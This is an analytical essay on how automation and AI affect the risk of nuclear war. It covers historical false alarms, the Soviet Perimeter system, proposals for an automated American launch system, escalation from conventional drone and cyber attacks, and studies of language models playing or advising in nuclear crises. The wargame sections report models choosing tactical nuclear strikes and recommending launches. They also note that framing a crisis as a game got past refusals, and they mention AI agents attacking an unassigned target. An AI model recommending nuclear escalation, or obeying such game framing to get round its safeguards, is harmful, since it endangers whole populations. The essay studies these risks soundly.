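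On 3 June 1980, US warning screens showed two incoming missiles, then none, then 200. The numbers made operators suspicious, according to The Black Vault, a website that collects government records. A faulty computer chip had caused the error. *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), a White House memo, reports that the computers produced almost the same false data three days later and some bomber crews started their engines. In March of that year, the Soviet Union had launched real missiles from the Kuril Islands. *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (Odom, 1980) reports that officers held a threat conference because one missile's possible track included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon.

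In 1979, people found the error because they had evidence that had not passed through the faulty part of the system. Studying NORAD's screens more closely would not have helped, because the test scenario was designed to look like an attack.

### How likely an alarm is to be real

Suppose, as an illustration, that a real attack has a one-in-a-million chance of starting on a given day, and that the warning system gives a false alarm one day in 1,000. If the system never misses a real attack, the chance that an alarm is real is

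0.000001 ÷ (0.000001 + 0.001) ≈ 0.1%

An officer who dismissed every alarm would be correct about 999 times in 1,000, but the one error could be disastrous. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Invented case | Chance that the alarm is real |
|---|---|
| Quiet day, one sensor | 0.1% |
| Quiet day, one sensor with a tenth as many false alarms | 1% |
| Quiet day, plus a second sensor that wrongly confirms one false alarm in 1,000 | 50% |
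| Crisis in which an attack has a 1% chance that day, one sensor | 91% |

The sensor in the second row would give a false alarm about once every 27 years. Most officers would never see one and might well believe the first alarm they saw, even though 99 in 100 alarms would be false. Podvig thinks false alarms from Soviet warning systems were less dangerous because the systems were unreliable and operators had learned to doubt them.

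A computer that launched whenever the first sensor gave an alarm would have a 31% chance of starting a war by mistake within a year. If it waited for the second sensor to give an alarm too, the chance would be about 1.8% over 50 years. This lower risk depends on the sensors failing independently. If both report through one computer and somebody loads a training tape into it, both will appear to show the same false attack.

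The last row is the most worrying, because a fault that officers would dismiss in calm times could look convincing in a crisis. The Union of Concerned Scientists notes that low tension between the superpowers made officers sceptical in 1979. An automatic system could account for the political situation only if someone had programmed it to, and leaders would be most likely to switch it on during a crisis.

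### What Petrov did in 1983

On the night of 26 September 1983, a computer at the command centre for Soviet early-warning satellites reported a missile launch from the United States, then several more a few minutes later. The satellites had formally entered service only nine months before. The staff checked the equipment and software and found no fault, but the satellite's pictures showed no missiles.

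The duty officer, Lieutenant-Colonel Stanislav Petrov, reported that the alarm was false. He thought a surprise attack was unlikely, and that the United States would not begin one with a handful of missiles. He also knew the system was new and had given false alarms. Investigators later found that the software had misread the satellite's signal in difficult lighting.

Podvig's evidence suggests that the computer had already sent the alarm up the chain, apparently as far as the General Staff, before Petrov gave his assessment, although some popular accounts say that he kept the warning to himself. Petrov had no power to launch anything, though popular accounts credit him with preventing a nuclear war. If he had called the attack real, his superiors might still have recognised the error. Even if they had not, Podvig thinks they would at most have sent the preliminary command. Podvig's conclusion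 is plausible, but the surviving records are thin, and nobody can be sure how frightened Soviet leaders would have acted that autumn, when relations with the United States were very tense.

The case proves that a warning computer can report an attack that isn't happening while passing every check its operators run. It also shows a person using knowledge the computer lacked about how a nuclear war would probably start. It does not prove that one man's judgment alone prevented a war, or that another officer would have decided the same way.

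A less famous Soviet malfunction better shows the value of involving many people. In the mid-1970s, about 30 missile command centres received an automatically generated order to go on combat alert. According to Podvig, only one obeyed, and the others recognised the order as a mistake. If the same program had controlled every centre, all of them would probably have gone on alert.

People also cause false alarms. In January 1978 a Soviet radar commander who was showing his site to a Communist Party official ran the live computer in training mode without telling his superiors. Command centres as high as the General Staff received a warning of a missile attack from China, and officers cancelled the warning about seven minutes before the predicted impact.

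### Perimeter

The Soviet Union built Perimeter, often called the Dead Hand, because it feared that an American strike could kill its leaders before they ordered retaliation. Blair revealed the system to the West in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (1993) after interviewing people who had designed and operated it.

In Blair's account, the General Staff would activate Perimeter during a crisis by sending part of the launch codes to a radio station in a bunker near Moscow. Equipment there monitored for nearby nuclear explosions and a loss of contact with the General Staff. If both occurred, the station would send a launch order to rockets hundreds of miles away that carried transmitters instead of warheads. These rockets would fly over the missile fields for about 30 minutes, broadcasting the order directly to the missiles, which could then launch without any action by their crews. In a test on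 13 November 1984, one such rocket relayed an order to a long-range missile in Kazakhstan, which then flew towards a target area in Kamchatka.

Sources disagree about whether anyone in the bunker could refuse to launch. Blair wrote that a small team had to carry out "certain mechanical procedures" and that everything else was automated. *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) says that the system passed launch authority to a lower-level official. *Strangelove redux* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2019) calls the system "semiautomated".

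According to Podvig, Soviet officials in the 1980s discussed a fully automatic mode, which they would switch on in a crisis and announce to the enemy. The documents indicate that the idea lacked support among the leadership and that the system never operated that way. Because they are internal records, they are the best evidence available on the dispute, but Podvig accepts that no outsider knows how much freedom the operators had. A launch would be a human-directed attack if an officer weighed the evidence and could refuse, but the team's presence would make little difference if it turned keys whenever the lights came on.

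Perimeter may have made a mistaken launch less likely, because leaders who expected retaliation to follow even if they died had less reason to launch on an uncertain warning. The false alarms described above could not have triggered Perimeter by themselves, because it also required explosions and a loss of contact. A nuclear accident that cut communications during a crisis might have triggered it.

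West Hawaii Today (2012) reports that Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who told Blair about Perimeter, thought keeping the system secret was "utter stupidity" because it could deter only an enemy who knew of it. Lowther and McGiffin cite a former commander of Russia's missile forces as saying that Perimeter still works and that Russia has improved it.

### The case for an American dead hand

Lowther and McGiffin, two American specialists in nuclear deterrence, argue that new Russian and Chinese weapons leave the president too little time to order a response. Stealthy cruise missiles are hard to detect, and hypersonic ones might arrive six minutes after launch. If an enemy believed it could kill the president or cut communications before an order went out, it might be tempted to strike first. Lowther and McGiffin proposed AI as a solution after finding drawbacks in three others: forces that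 can survive a first strike, a policy of striking first, and missiles close enough to Russia or China to put their leaders under the same pressure.

They gave more detail five years later, in War on the Rocks' *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*. Soon after an election, the new president would go through possible attacks with advisers and choose a response to each. In manual mode, the system would detect an attack and remind the president of the chosen response that best fitted it. In automatic mode, the system would carry out that response itself. Several differently designed algorithms would have to agree at each stage, and a person would step in if they did not. In a crisis, the president could switch to automatic mode and tell the enemy about the switch.

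O'Brien (2019), in *Whither Skynet?*, a reply to their first article, disputes the claim about warning time. He says hypersonic gliders give leaders more warning than ordinary ballistic missiles because they are slower over long distances. Russia's nuclear torpedo can threaten ports but not a command centre in Nebraska. Cruise missiles fired from submarines near Washington are a real danger, but they already were during the Cold War. He also expects an enemy to feed an automatic system false data before a war and attack its sensors once the war begins, so the system would have to judge an attack when its information was worst.

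O'Brien prefers cheaper ways to protect a president's ability to respond, such as mobile command posts, refuelling the presidential aircraft in flight, or sealed letters that tell submarine captains what to do if the government is gone. According to Blair, American commanders had authority to retaliate in some circumstances from the 1950s until at least the mid-1980s. Such delegation has risks, but it leaves the decision with someone who can look at the situation.

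Using several algorithms, as proposed, is a weaker safeguard than it sounds. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, separately written programs often failed on the same inputs, and nobody has data from a real nuclear war to train or test the proposed algorithms. The American design would also react to incoming weapons, whereas Perimeter waited for explosions. This difference matters because every false alarm described here was about incoming weapons.

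Lowther and McGiffin are more convincing when they complain that presidents do not take part in nuclear exercises and would have to make the decision without practice. Choosing responses in advance could help, but a president can do that without letting a computer carry them out.

### Automated threats and British MPs

A government might also automate a launch to frighten an opponent. A nuclear threat against another nuclear power is hard to believe, because carrying it out would invite destruction. Automation makes the threat more believable because fear of retaliation would not stop a computer from launching. Players in RAND's wargame used autonomy to show resolve for a similar reason.

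Schwartz and Horowitz tested this idea on the British public and on members of Parliament. In their scenario, set in 2030, Russia has invaded Estonia, and Vladimir Putin threatens to use at least one nuclear weapon against NATO if it attacks his forces with missiles or aircraft. In one version Putin decides whether to launch, while in the other an AI system will launch automatically once it detects a NATO attack. In both, British and American intelligence agencies confirm that he has given the order.

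| | First public sample | Second public sample | MPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | September 2023 | February 2024 | October 2024 |
| People | 800 | About 1,060 | 117 |
| Versions each person saw | One | One | Both, in random order |
| Expected chance that Russia would carry out the threat | 12.3 points higher if automated | Significantly higher if automated | About 39% either way |
| Support for defying the threat | Significantly lower if automated | Lower, but not significantly | About 9 points lower if automated |
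| Expected risk of an accidental launch | Over 13 points higher if automated | Significantly higher if automated | No significant difference |

In the first sample, 20% strongly opposed defying the automated threat, compared with 10.9% for the ordinary one. Between 42% and 47% still supported defying Putin, whichever version they saw. The second sample read softer wording that left out the statement that a computer, rather than Putin, would make the final decision.

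Automation made MPs more willing to back down, which is odd because it did not make them think a nuclear attack was more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have felt less certain of their estimates, or thought that backing down would be easier to defend to voters. The result could also be due to chance, since the nine-point difference amounts to only about 10 of the 117 MPs. If the three measures were independent and automation affected none of them, at least one would still show a difference this strong about 6% of the time.

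The scenario also removed a major doubt by having intelligence agencies confirm that the system was on. A real government would have trouble proving this, since it could announce an automatic launch system while secretly keeping control. The experiment measured opinions about one imaginary crisis rather than decisions in a real one. Schwartz and Horowitz acknowledge the mixed findings in their journal article. Their later policy summary, *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026), opens by saying that automated threats were more credible and made respondents more willing to back down. The opening does not mention that the MPs did not find these threats more credible.

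The evidence suggests that a reckless leader could see some advantage in automating nuclear launch, but it is too weak to show that the threat of automated launch would work. Even if the threat worked, the system might still launch after a false alarm.

### Where AI is entering in 2026

Governments say little about AI in their nuclear forces, but some of its uses are public. In March 2026 the commander of US Strategic Command, which runs American nuclear forces, called AI and machine learning "integral" to its mission because they help it interpret vast streams of data (Arms Control Association, *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, 2026). The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* says AI is entering intelligence analysis, cyber operations, targeting and decision support. These support nuclear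 operations, but many are not part of the launch system.

AI could help warning systems distinguish a missile from sunlight or a satellite launch. It could also help with planning by comparing targets and forces and offering a commander a list of options. If an attack damaged the communications network, automation could find a working route for an order. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, thought that such automation could prevent accidents and give leaders more time. They also expected governments to accept riskier forms of automation if those governments doubted their ability to retaliate. There is less public evidence of automation being used for communications than for data analysis.

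### What governments have promised

The 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review promised that a person would take part in every step "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. The word "informing" broadens the pledge, since it can include warning and advice as well as the launch. Britain and France made similar commitments later that year, according to *Nukes and AI*, a ChinaTalk interview with two former American officials.

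In November 2024, President Biden and President Xi Jinping of China affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Pranay Vaddi, who had worked on arms control at the White House, told ChinaTalk that this was a simpler statement he would not call an agreement. It does not cover who or what gathers the evidence for the decision, and neither country can check how the other uses AI. Russia has made no such pledge, according to Schwartz and Horowitz, and India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea are not part of any of these statements.

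American law is narrower than the 2022 review. In the fiscal 2025 defence authorisation act, Congress declared it national policy that AI should not compromise the principle that people must act to carry out a president's nuclear decision. That would rule out a launch with no human action, but it still allows extensive use of AI in warning. In late 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted a non-binding resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command and control.

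None of these statements settles how much a person must know or do. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) points out that "human in the loop" has no agreed definition, and that governments have not agreed on a way to hold one another to it. A president who chose a response years earlier and then switched on Lowther and McGiffin's automatic mode could claim to have made the decision.

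### When a person's approval adds little

Officers recognised the 1979 attack warning as false because they could compare NORAD's screens with data from satellites and radars, and Petrov could look at the satellite's pictures as well as the computer's warning. An AI system might combine all this into one display showing a 98% probability of attack. If the software was wrong, even a sceptical officer who saw only that display would have no evidence of the error. Automation bias would also make officers more likely to trust the display.

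As an invented example, suppose the software reports ten false attacks over several decades, and an officer in the loop reviews each report. If officers with a separate source of evidence wrongly accept one false report in 100, the chance that they accept at least one of the ten is about 10%. If officers without that evidence accept nine in ten, the chance is almost 100%.

This is a reason to keep some evidence separate from the AI, but not to keep AI out of warning altogether. Chris McGuire, who suggested in 2021 that the United States promise not to use AI for nuclear decisions, told ChinaTalk that banning AI throughout command and control would be a serious mistake because AI can improve detection. Better detection would reduce false alarms, but it could also make officers trust the remaining ones too much.

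The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants every nuclear state to carry out fail-safe reviews, regular, independent checks that nuclear weapons and related systems are safe from accidental, mistaken or unauthorised use. It argues that older reviews assumed that systems behave largely as designed, that human judgment stays central and that engineers can test the technology adequately. With AI, reviewers would have to check each of these assumptions. They would first need to find out where AI is used, including in intelligence and cyber systems outside the nuclear chain of command.

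Reviewers could trace the evidence that reaches the president to see whether two seemingly separate warnings depend on the same software or data. They could also recreate the false alarm of November 1979 by feeding a false attack into an isolated copy of the warning system and timing how long officers take to reject it. If the officers needed ten minutes and the president had to decide in eight, the president would have to approve or refuse a launch before learning that the warning was false.

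## How conventional attacks and AI advice could lead to nuclear use

A leader might order a nuclear attack even without a false alarm or a computer in control of the launch. An enemy's conventional weapons or software might damage systems that the leader's nuclear forces depend on, and the damage could look like an attempt to disarm those forces. The leader's army might be losing a conventional war so fast that nuclear weapons seem the only way to avoid defeat. Or the leader might trust an AI adviser that recommends a nuclear strike.

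### Equipment that serves both kinds of war

Armed forces often use the same equipment for conventional and nuclear war. American early-warning satellites detect both nuclear and conventional missiles, Russia's Tu-95 bombers can carry nuclear cruise missiles as well as the conventional ones they fire at Ukraine, and China's DF-26 missile can carry either kind of warhead. An enemy has ordinary military reasons to attack this equipment, but the country attacked may think the enemy is preparing a nuclear strike. Russia's published doctrine allows nuclear use after an attack on sites whose loss would disrupt a nuclear response. The American Nuclear Posture Review of 2018 contained a similar warning.

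Horowitz and colleagues distinguish accidental escalation, in which a state does something it did not intend, from inadvertent escalation, in which it acts deliberately without knowing that it is crossing an enemy's red line. Escalation is accidental if a drone misidentifies a nuclear command post as a field headquarters and attacks it. It is inadvertent if the drone correctly attacks a regional command post, but its owner did not know that the post also relayed nuclear orders. Better target recognition would prevent only accidental escalation.

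Suppose a country has 100 launchers that look alike, and 20 of them carry nuclear warheads. In a conventional war, an enemy's autonomous drones destroy 60 launchers at random. The defender loses about 12 of the 20 nuclear-armed launchers and does not know whether the attack is over. Human planners could not see inside the launchers either, but they could spare bases known to handle nuclear warheads, or pause if the defender reacted with alarm.

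Software can cause similar fears without destroying anything. An intruder who is only gathering information may leave the same traces as one preparing to block a launch order. Horowitz and colleagues worry that autonomous software might wander into an enemy's nuclear networks during a crisis. This possibility seemed more speculative in 2019 than it has since July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked a company nobody had told them to attack. A third country could also take over one side's autonomous weapon and use it to attack the other side's nuclear forces, hoping to make its two rivals fight.

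Conventional attacks have already hit equipment that supports nuclear forces. In May 2024, a Ukrainian drone damaged a Russian early-warning radar at Armavir, and American officials privately expressed concern. The Arms Control Association says that India attacked infrastructure related to Pakistan's nuclear weapons during the two countries' 2025 war, but does not name the target. India struck an air base near the headquarters that manages Pakistan's nuclear arsenal, but denied hitting a suspected nuclear storage site elsewhere. Neither Russia nor Pakistan responded with nuclear weapons.

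### Operation Spiderweb

The largest attack on nuclear-capable aircraft took place on 1 June 2025. Ukraine's security service, the SBU, had planned it for 18 months, according to Janes' *Activity analysis*. CSIS's *How Ukraine’s Operation “Spider’s Web” Redefines Asymmetric Warfare* reports that Ukrainian operatives smuggled about 150 small drones and 300 explosive charges into Russia. Trucks carried the drones, hidden in cabins, to within a few kilometres of the airfields. The SBU aimed at five bases but hit four, because the munitions meant for Ukrainka, in the far east of Russia, exploded on the way. That may partly explain why, by Ukraine's count, only 117 drones took part.

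Estimates of the damage differ widely. Ukraine's figures and *The Washington Post*'s satellite analysis come from Stars and Stripes (2025). The American estimate comes from AviationNews.eu's *U.S. Estimates Ukraine Destroyed 10 Russian Warplanes in Weekend Drone Strikes*, and the Russian one from TechRadar's *One year ago, Ukraine launched Operation Spiderweb*.

| Source of estimate | Aircraft damaged or destroyed | Of these, destroyed |
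|---|---|---|
| Ukraine | 41 | 12 |
| American officials | Up to 20 | About 10 |
| Satellite images | At least 12 | Not stated |
| Russia | 11 losses | Not stated |

Ukraine estimated the damage at $7 billion, or about $171 million per aircraft, while Russia estimated it at $26 million, or about $2.4 million per aircraft. The Russian figure could make sense only as the book value of very old aircraft. Russia no longer builds the Tu-95 or the Tu-22M3, the two main types of bomber hit, so it cannot simply buy replacements.

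Accounts also differ on how autonomous the drones were. Grey Dynamics' *Operation Spiderweb* infers that they followed programmed routes or used onboard guidance, because operators were probably not near the bases. This inference is weak, because a pilot can control a drone from much further away. Chatham House's *Ukraine's Operation Spider's Web is a game-changer for modern drone warfare* (2025) describes the drones as remotely operated, and Grosswald's *The Deep Rear Is Dead* reports that the control links ran over Russia's mobile phone network. It also says that software recognised the outlines of bombers and that the drones had autonomous modes. Operators could still have picked the final targets, as Just Security reports, which would make the attack human-directed. Full autonomy would have freed 117 pilots for a day but done little to shorten the 18 months of planning and smuggling.

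Keith Kellogg, President Trump's envoy for Ukraine, warned that attacking part of an enemy's nuclear forces raises the risk because nobody knows how the enemy will react. Russia called the attack terrorism but still attended peace talks in Istanbul the next day. On 4 June Vladimir Putin told Trump that he would have to respond, according to Trump. Two nights later Russia fired more than 400 drones and about 40 missiles at Ukraine, which the Russian defence ministry described as retaliation. Russia had already been attacking Ukrainian cities for years, so it is hard to say how much of this it would have done anyway. There is no public evidence that Russia put its nuclear forces on higher alert.

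Russia had good reasons not to fear that Ukraine was disarming it. Most of its ready long-range nuclear warheads are on submarines and land-based missiles, which the drones did not hit. Ukraine also has no nuclear weapons to use in a follow-up attack. If the United States had destroyed the same bombers, Russian leaders would have had to consider whether their missile silos were next.

### Whether autonomous systems could disarm a nuclear power

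A country that wants to be able to retaliate hides some of its nuclear weapons on submarines or trucks. Some analysts argue that AI and cheap sensors will make it possible to find these weapons, but Horowitz and colleagues are doubtful. One such argument depends on satellites passing over the roads every 24 minutes, with drones filling the gaps. A truck moving at 40 kilometres an hour covers 16 kilometres between satellite passes, and its crew can also use decoys and camouflage.

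Submarines are harder to find. An attacker must detect a submarine, identify it, track it and bring a weapon within range, which can take hours or days. Small underwater drones have short-range sensors and limited battery life, so covering even a modest area of ocean would take a great many of them. Radio also works poorly under water, so it is difficult for a drone that has found a submarine to report it.

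An attacker would have to find nearly every nuclear launcher. If each of 100 launchers independently had a 95% chance of being destroyed, the attacker would have about a 0.6% chance of destroying them all, and five would survive on average. Horowitz and colleagues point out that even one missed weapon could destroy a city.

However, they add that leaders may act on mistaken beliefs about these systems. A government that thinks autonomous drones are tracking its submarines may put its forces on higher alert, or let lower-ranking commanders launch nuclear weapons without further permission. Either step makes a mistaken or unauthorised launch more likely, even if the drones have found nothing.

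### Losing a conventional war too quickly

Nuclear powers have long planned to use nuclear weapons if they were losing a conventional war. In the 1950s the United States relied on them to make up for the larger armies of the Soviet Union and its allies. Pakistan has indicated that it might use them in a limited way against an Indian advance, and some analysts expect Russia to use them in a similarly limited way. If autonomous weapons gave one side a large conventional advantage, the other would have more reason to threaten nuclear use. Horowitz and colleagues quote Russian strategists who wrote in 2009 that robotic systems might one day match "the battlefield efficiency of nuclear weapons".

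Machines also react faster than people, so a force that uses many of them could fight faster. The leaders of a slower force might fear losing before they understood what was happening, and might escalate while they still could. They might also prepare for such a war in peacetime by adopting a policy of striking first.

In a hypothetical example, an army loses 0.5% of its original force every hour, and its staff need 12 hours to compile an accurate report of the losses. By the time the report arrives, the army has lost 6%. If the enemy's autonomous weapons raise the losses to 4% an hour, the army has lost 48% by the time its leaders find out. They might then assume the worst about everything they still cannot see.

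Horowitz and colleagues also argue that autonomous systems could give leaders more time to decide by showing them more clearly how the fighting is going. In the example, if software cut the reporting time to one hour, the leaders would learn of the heavier losses after losing only 4%. Better information could also reassure a government that no surprise attack was under way, and an enemy who knew this would have less reason to try one. They caution that a form of automation may be safe when one side has it but harmful when both do, because neither side may feel able to wait if both can respond at machine speed.

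Autonomous weapons might also reduce reliance on nuclear weapons. Much of the technology is commercial and spreads quickly, so weaker armies may gain more from it than strong ones. A country that can defend itself with cheap drones has less need to threaten a nuclear strike.

Recent wars suggest that even a fast defeat would take days rather than minutes, because aircraft and munitions limit the pace of attacks, as they did in Iran. Defeat could come faster in a flash war between swarms, but a government would probably still have hours to consider whether losing a battle was worse than starting a nuclear war.

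Nuclear powers have also suffered serious conventional defeats without using nuclear weapons. Chinese troops drove the US army back in Korea in 1950, and Russia lost much of Ukraine's Kharkiv region within days in September 2022. But neither defeat threatened either country's survival or its nuclear forces. The bombing of Iran was fast and heavy, but Iran had no nuclear weapons.

### Language models as leaders

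AI advice could affect decisions in any kind of war, and pledges that humans will decide whether to use nuclear weapons usually include little about where their advice comes from. Researchers have therefore tested language models, the programs behind chatbots, in imaginary crises to see what they choose.

In an early study published in 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had five AI models run eight invented countries. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that most of the models escalated, often suddenly and with no reliable pattern, and in rare cases used nuclear weapons. Developers have long since replaced those models.

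Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, tested three newer models: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each model played six games against each of the other two and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. In each game, two players led fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

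In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons for limited strikes on military targets. Claude did so in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a lower level of nuclear escalation, and a rule that simulated accidents raised it to the maximum. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions. After one side threatened or used nuclear weapons, the other backed down 25% of the time.

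GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in all eight of its games with a deadline and in one of the six without a deadline. This fits the idea that leaders take more drastic steps when they are running out of time, but Payne acknowledges that the games with deadlines also had different stories.

The rules encouraged players to use nuclear weapons. A player gained territory by choosing a more forceful action than the other side, and a big enough lead won the game. Threats to destroy cities had much less effect until someone had used a nuclear weapon, which gave players a reason to use one. One scenario even included the line "Success requires decisive nuclear action". The wording of the scenarios cannot fully explain the nuclear use, however. The scenarios for the nine games without a deadline did not mention nuclear weapons, but players still used them in eight of those games, all except GPT-5.2's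 game against itself.

### Language models as advisers

A model that plays a ruthless leader might still give a real leader cautious advice. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) asked nine models to advise a country called Alpha, the only one with nuclear weapons, on its move in the last round of a contest with Beta, which could not retaliate. Touchent told the models that Alpha's leaders expected to win, and the instructions did not mention civilians or ethics. Touchent ran each combination of model, language and starting position 30 times.

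Five of the nine models recommended a launch in most runs, regardless of language and even when Alpha was already winning. With Alpha well ahead, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a launch in only 40% of runs in English and none in Japanese. Adding one sentence that told it to do all its reasoning in English, an instruction unrelated to strategy, raised the English rate from 40% to 93%. When it was told to reason in Japanese about the same English prompt, the rate was 37%.

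Touchent presented the task as an academic game because several models, especially Claude Sonnet, refused to answer when he asked them directly whether to launch a nuclear strike. This supports the objection that role-play is not advice. It also means a user could get around such a refusal by calling the crisis a game.

Jensen and colleagues, from CSIS and the data company Scale AI, tested something closer to ordinary advice. They wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and asked eight models to choose among fixed options. Each model answered every version of every question five times, for about 380,000 answers in total. Each model recommended nuclear use in less than 2% of its answers on escalation, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. Nuclear threats were more common. The share of answers recommending either a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM,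 both Chinese models.

GPT-5.2 took part in all three studies, which shows how much the set-up matters.

| Study | GPT-5.2's role | What nuclear use achieved | How often it chose nuclear use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payne | Leader of a nuclear power | Territory, at a cost in forces | In 64% of games |
| Touchent | Adviser against a defenceless opponent | Certain victory | In 93 to 100% of runs |
| Jensen and colleagues | Adviser choosing one of five options | No score | In under 2% of answers |

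Part of the gap between Payne's result and that of Jensen and colleagues arises because Payne counted whole games, while Jensen and colleagues counted single answers. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average. If a model had the same chance of using nuclear weapons on every turn, nuclear use in 64% of games would correspond to a chance of about 6% per turn. Even a low rate per answer can add up over a long crisis. A leader who asked for advice 16 times, with a 2% chance of a nuclear recommendation each time, would have a 28% chance of getting at least one.

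### Comparing models with people

None of these three studies had human players, so they cannot show that models are more willing than people to use nuclear weapons. Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in *Human vs. Machine* (2024), but their game about a crisis between the United States and China had no nuclear options. Payne describes the models in that game as significantly more aggressive than the experts, while *Human vs. Machine* says more cautiously that the models' responses "can be more aggressive", depending on the scenario.

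The closest evidence on humans comes from other wargames and surveys. The political scientist Reid Pauly studied records of American wargames from 1958 to 1972 and found that the officials and experts who played were generally reluctant to use nuclear weapons. Ordinary people may be less reluctant. In a survey by Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino, published in 2017, a majority of Americans approved of a nuclear strike on an Iranian city if it would save the lives of 20,000 American soldiers.

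Human players and survey respondents lack real stakes too, since nobody dies if they choose badly. Comparing a model in a game with Kennedy in the Cuban missile crisis is therefore unfair. A fair test would put people and models through the same game with the same instructions. If people also used nuclear weapons in most of Payne's games, the rules would probably explain why.

### How a leader might use the advice

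Inconsistent advice can be dangerous even if most of it is cautious. In the study by Jensen and colleagues, all five answers to the same escalation question agreed only 43% of the time. For 24% of the questions, a model recommended a nuclear option in some answers and a non-nuclear one in others. A general who wanted support for a nuclear threat could keep asking until the model gave it, then show the president only that answer.

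On average, the models also recommended nuclear threats or use more often when advising North Korea (31% of answers) than when advising the United States (10%). Some of this difference may reflect the countries' actual policies rather than bias. Adding sentences about a threat to the country's survival and the possibility of a nuclear strike raised the rate by at most about 8 percentage points, much less than the changes Touchent found.

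The Arms Control Association fears that commanders under pressure will overlook more creative solutions when an algorithm gives them a list of options. Jensen and colleagues tested something similar by letting the models reject every option on a small sample of questions. The models did so in 12 of 64 answers about escalation. Across all topics, their alternatives mostly combined existing options or added conditions, such as diplomacy backed by pressure. A fixed list therefore leaves out some useful compromises, although a staff officer could easily think of them too.

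Leaders can also build their own fears into a system and then treat its output as independent evidence. In the early 1980s, Soviet intelligence used a computer program called VRYAN to look for signs of an American surprise attack. Its officers abroad had orders to report such signs, so they kept sending it worrying information whether or not they believed it. Horowitz and colleagues warn that AI could repeat this pattern, especially if leaders assume that a machine cannot be biased. Good performance in peacetime would make the problem worse, because leaders would come to trust a system that nobody had tested in a nuclear crisis.

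### How strong the evidence is for each route

The argument that attacks on shared systems could cause escalation is based on real events, but none of those events led to nuclear use. They show that a nuclear power can tolerate some damage to its bombers or radars. But none of them seriously threatened the victim's ability to retaliate, so they are weak evidence about a war between two nuclear powers in which hundreds of such targets were attacked within days. The danger is probably greatest with forces like China's medium-range missiles, because an enemy may be unable to attack the conventional weapons without also destroying nuclear ones.

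There is less evidence that a fast defeat would lead to nuclear use. Military doctrines and past planning make it plausible, but no nuclear power has faced a rapid defeat that put its survival at stake. It is also unclear whether autonomous weapons would make defeats much faster or mainly help the weaker side avoid them.

Researchers have far more data on AI advice, but almost all of it concerns what models recommend, and the recommendations change greatly with the instructions. Nobody has measured how often such advice would change a leader's decision. An experiment could give officials the same crisis with and without an AI recommendation, and make some of the recommendations plainly wrong. If the officials rejected nearly all of the wrong ones, the inconsistency of the models' recommendations would matter much less.

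## Regaining control after an error

A leader can reject bad advice from an AI model before acting on it, but an autonomous weapon that has started attacking the wrong targets keeps going until somebody stops it or it runs out of targets or ammunition. The time to corrective action is the time it takes to notice that something is wrong, understand it, decide what to do, reach the weapon and stop it.

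In the earlier illustration, 50 launchers with a shared fault killed 1,500 people in five minutes, or five people a second. The table divides those five minutes among the stages, using invented times, and adds a real case in which each stage went wrong.

| Stage | Time | Deaths meanwhile | Real failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing | 60 s | 300 | Knight Capital, 2012: nobody acted on 97 warning e-mails |
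| Understanding | 120 s | 600 | Three Mile Island, 1979: operators thought an open valve was closed |
| Deciding | 60 s | 300 | Knight Capital, 2012: staff had no rule for when to disconnect |
| Reaching the weapon | 30 s | 150 | Fire Scout drone, 2010: operators lost the radio link |
| Stopping it | 30 s | 150 | Target drone, 1956: interceptors fired 208 rockets and missed |

An unarmed Fire Scout, a US Navy helicopter drone, should have returned to base when it lost contact with its operators. A software fault prevented this, and it flew about 37 kilometres towards Washington before they regained control. In 1956 the Navy lost control of another unarmed drone, an old fighter converted into a target. Two Air Force jets tried to shoot it down over California, but their rockets missed and started brush fires, and the drone crashed in the desert when it ran out of fuel.

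### Two valves at Three Mile Island

At 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps that supplied water to a reactor's steam generators stopped at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Automatic systems ended the chain reaction within seconds, but the fuel still needed cooling. Valves on the emergency water lines were closed when they should have been open. A relief valve had also opened to let off pressure, as designed, but then stuck open, letting cooling water escape.

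According to Scharre, the operators took eight minutes to find the closed valves and about 2 hours 20 minutes to find the relief valve that had stuck open. A maintenance tag covered one of the two lights that would have revealed the closed valves, and nobody knows why the operators missed the other light. The relief valve was harder to find because, according to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the instruments indicated that it was closed. Its light showed only that the electric power holding it open had gone off, and the operators assumed that the valve had then shut.

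The operators had noticed within seconds that something was wrong, and about 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes. But the alarms did not help them find the cause. A misleading water gauge made them think the reactor had too much water, so they turned down the emergency pumps, which made the shortage worse. The drain pipe beyond the open valve was very hot, but the operators were used to high readings there because of a small leak. More than a third of the cooling water escaped in the first 100 minutes, and part of the core melted. Nobody died, but the clean-up cost about $1 billion.

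A weapon's display could mislead its crew in the same way if it showed the last command sent to a launcher rather than what the launcher was doing. It might read "standby" because somebody had pressed the standby button, even if the launcher never received the command. A separate sensor on the launcher would be a better check.

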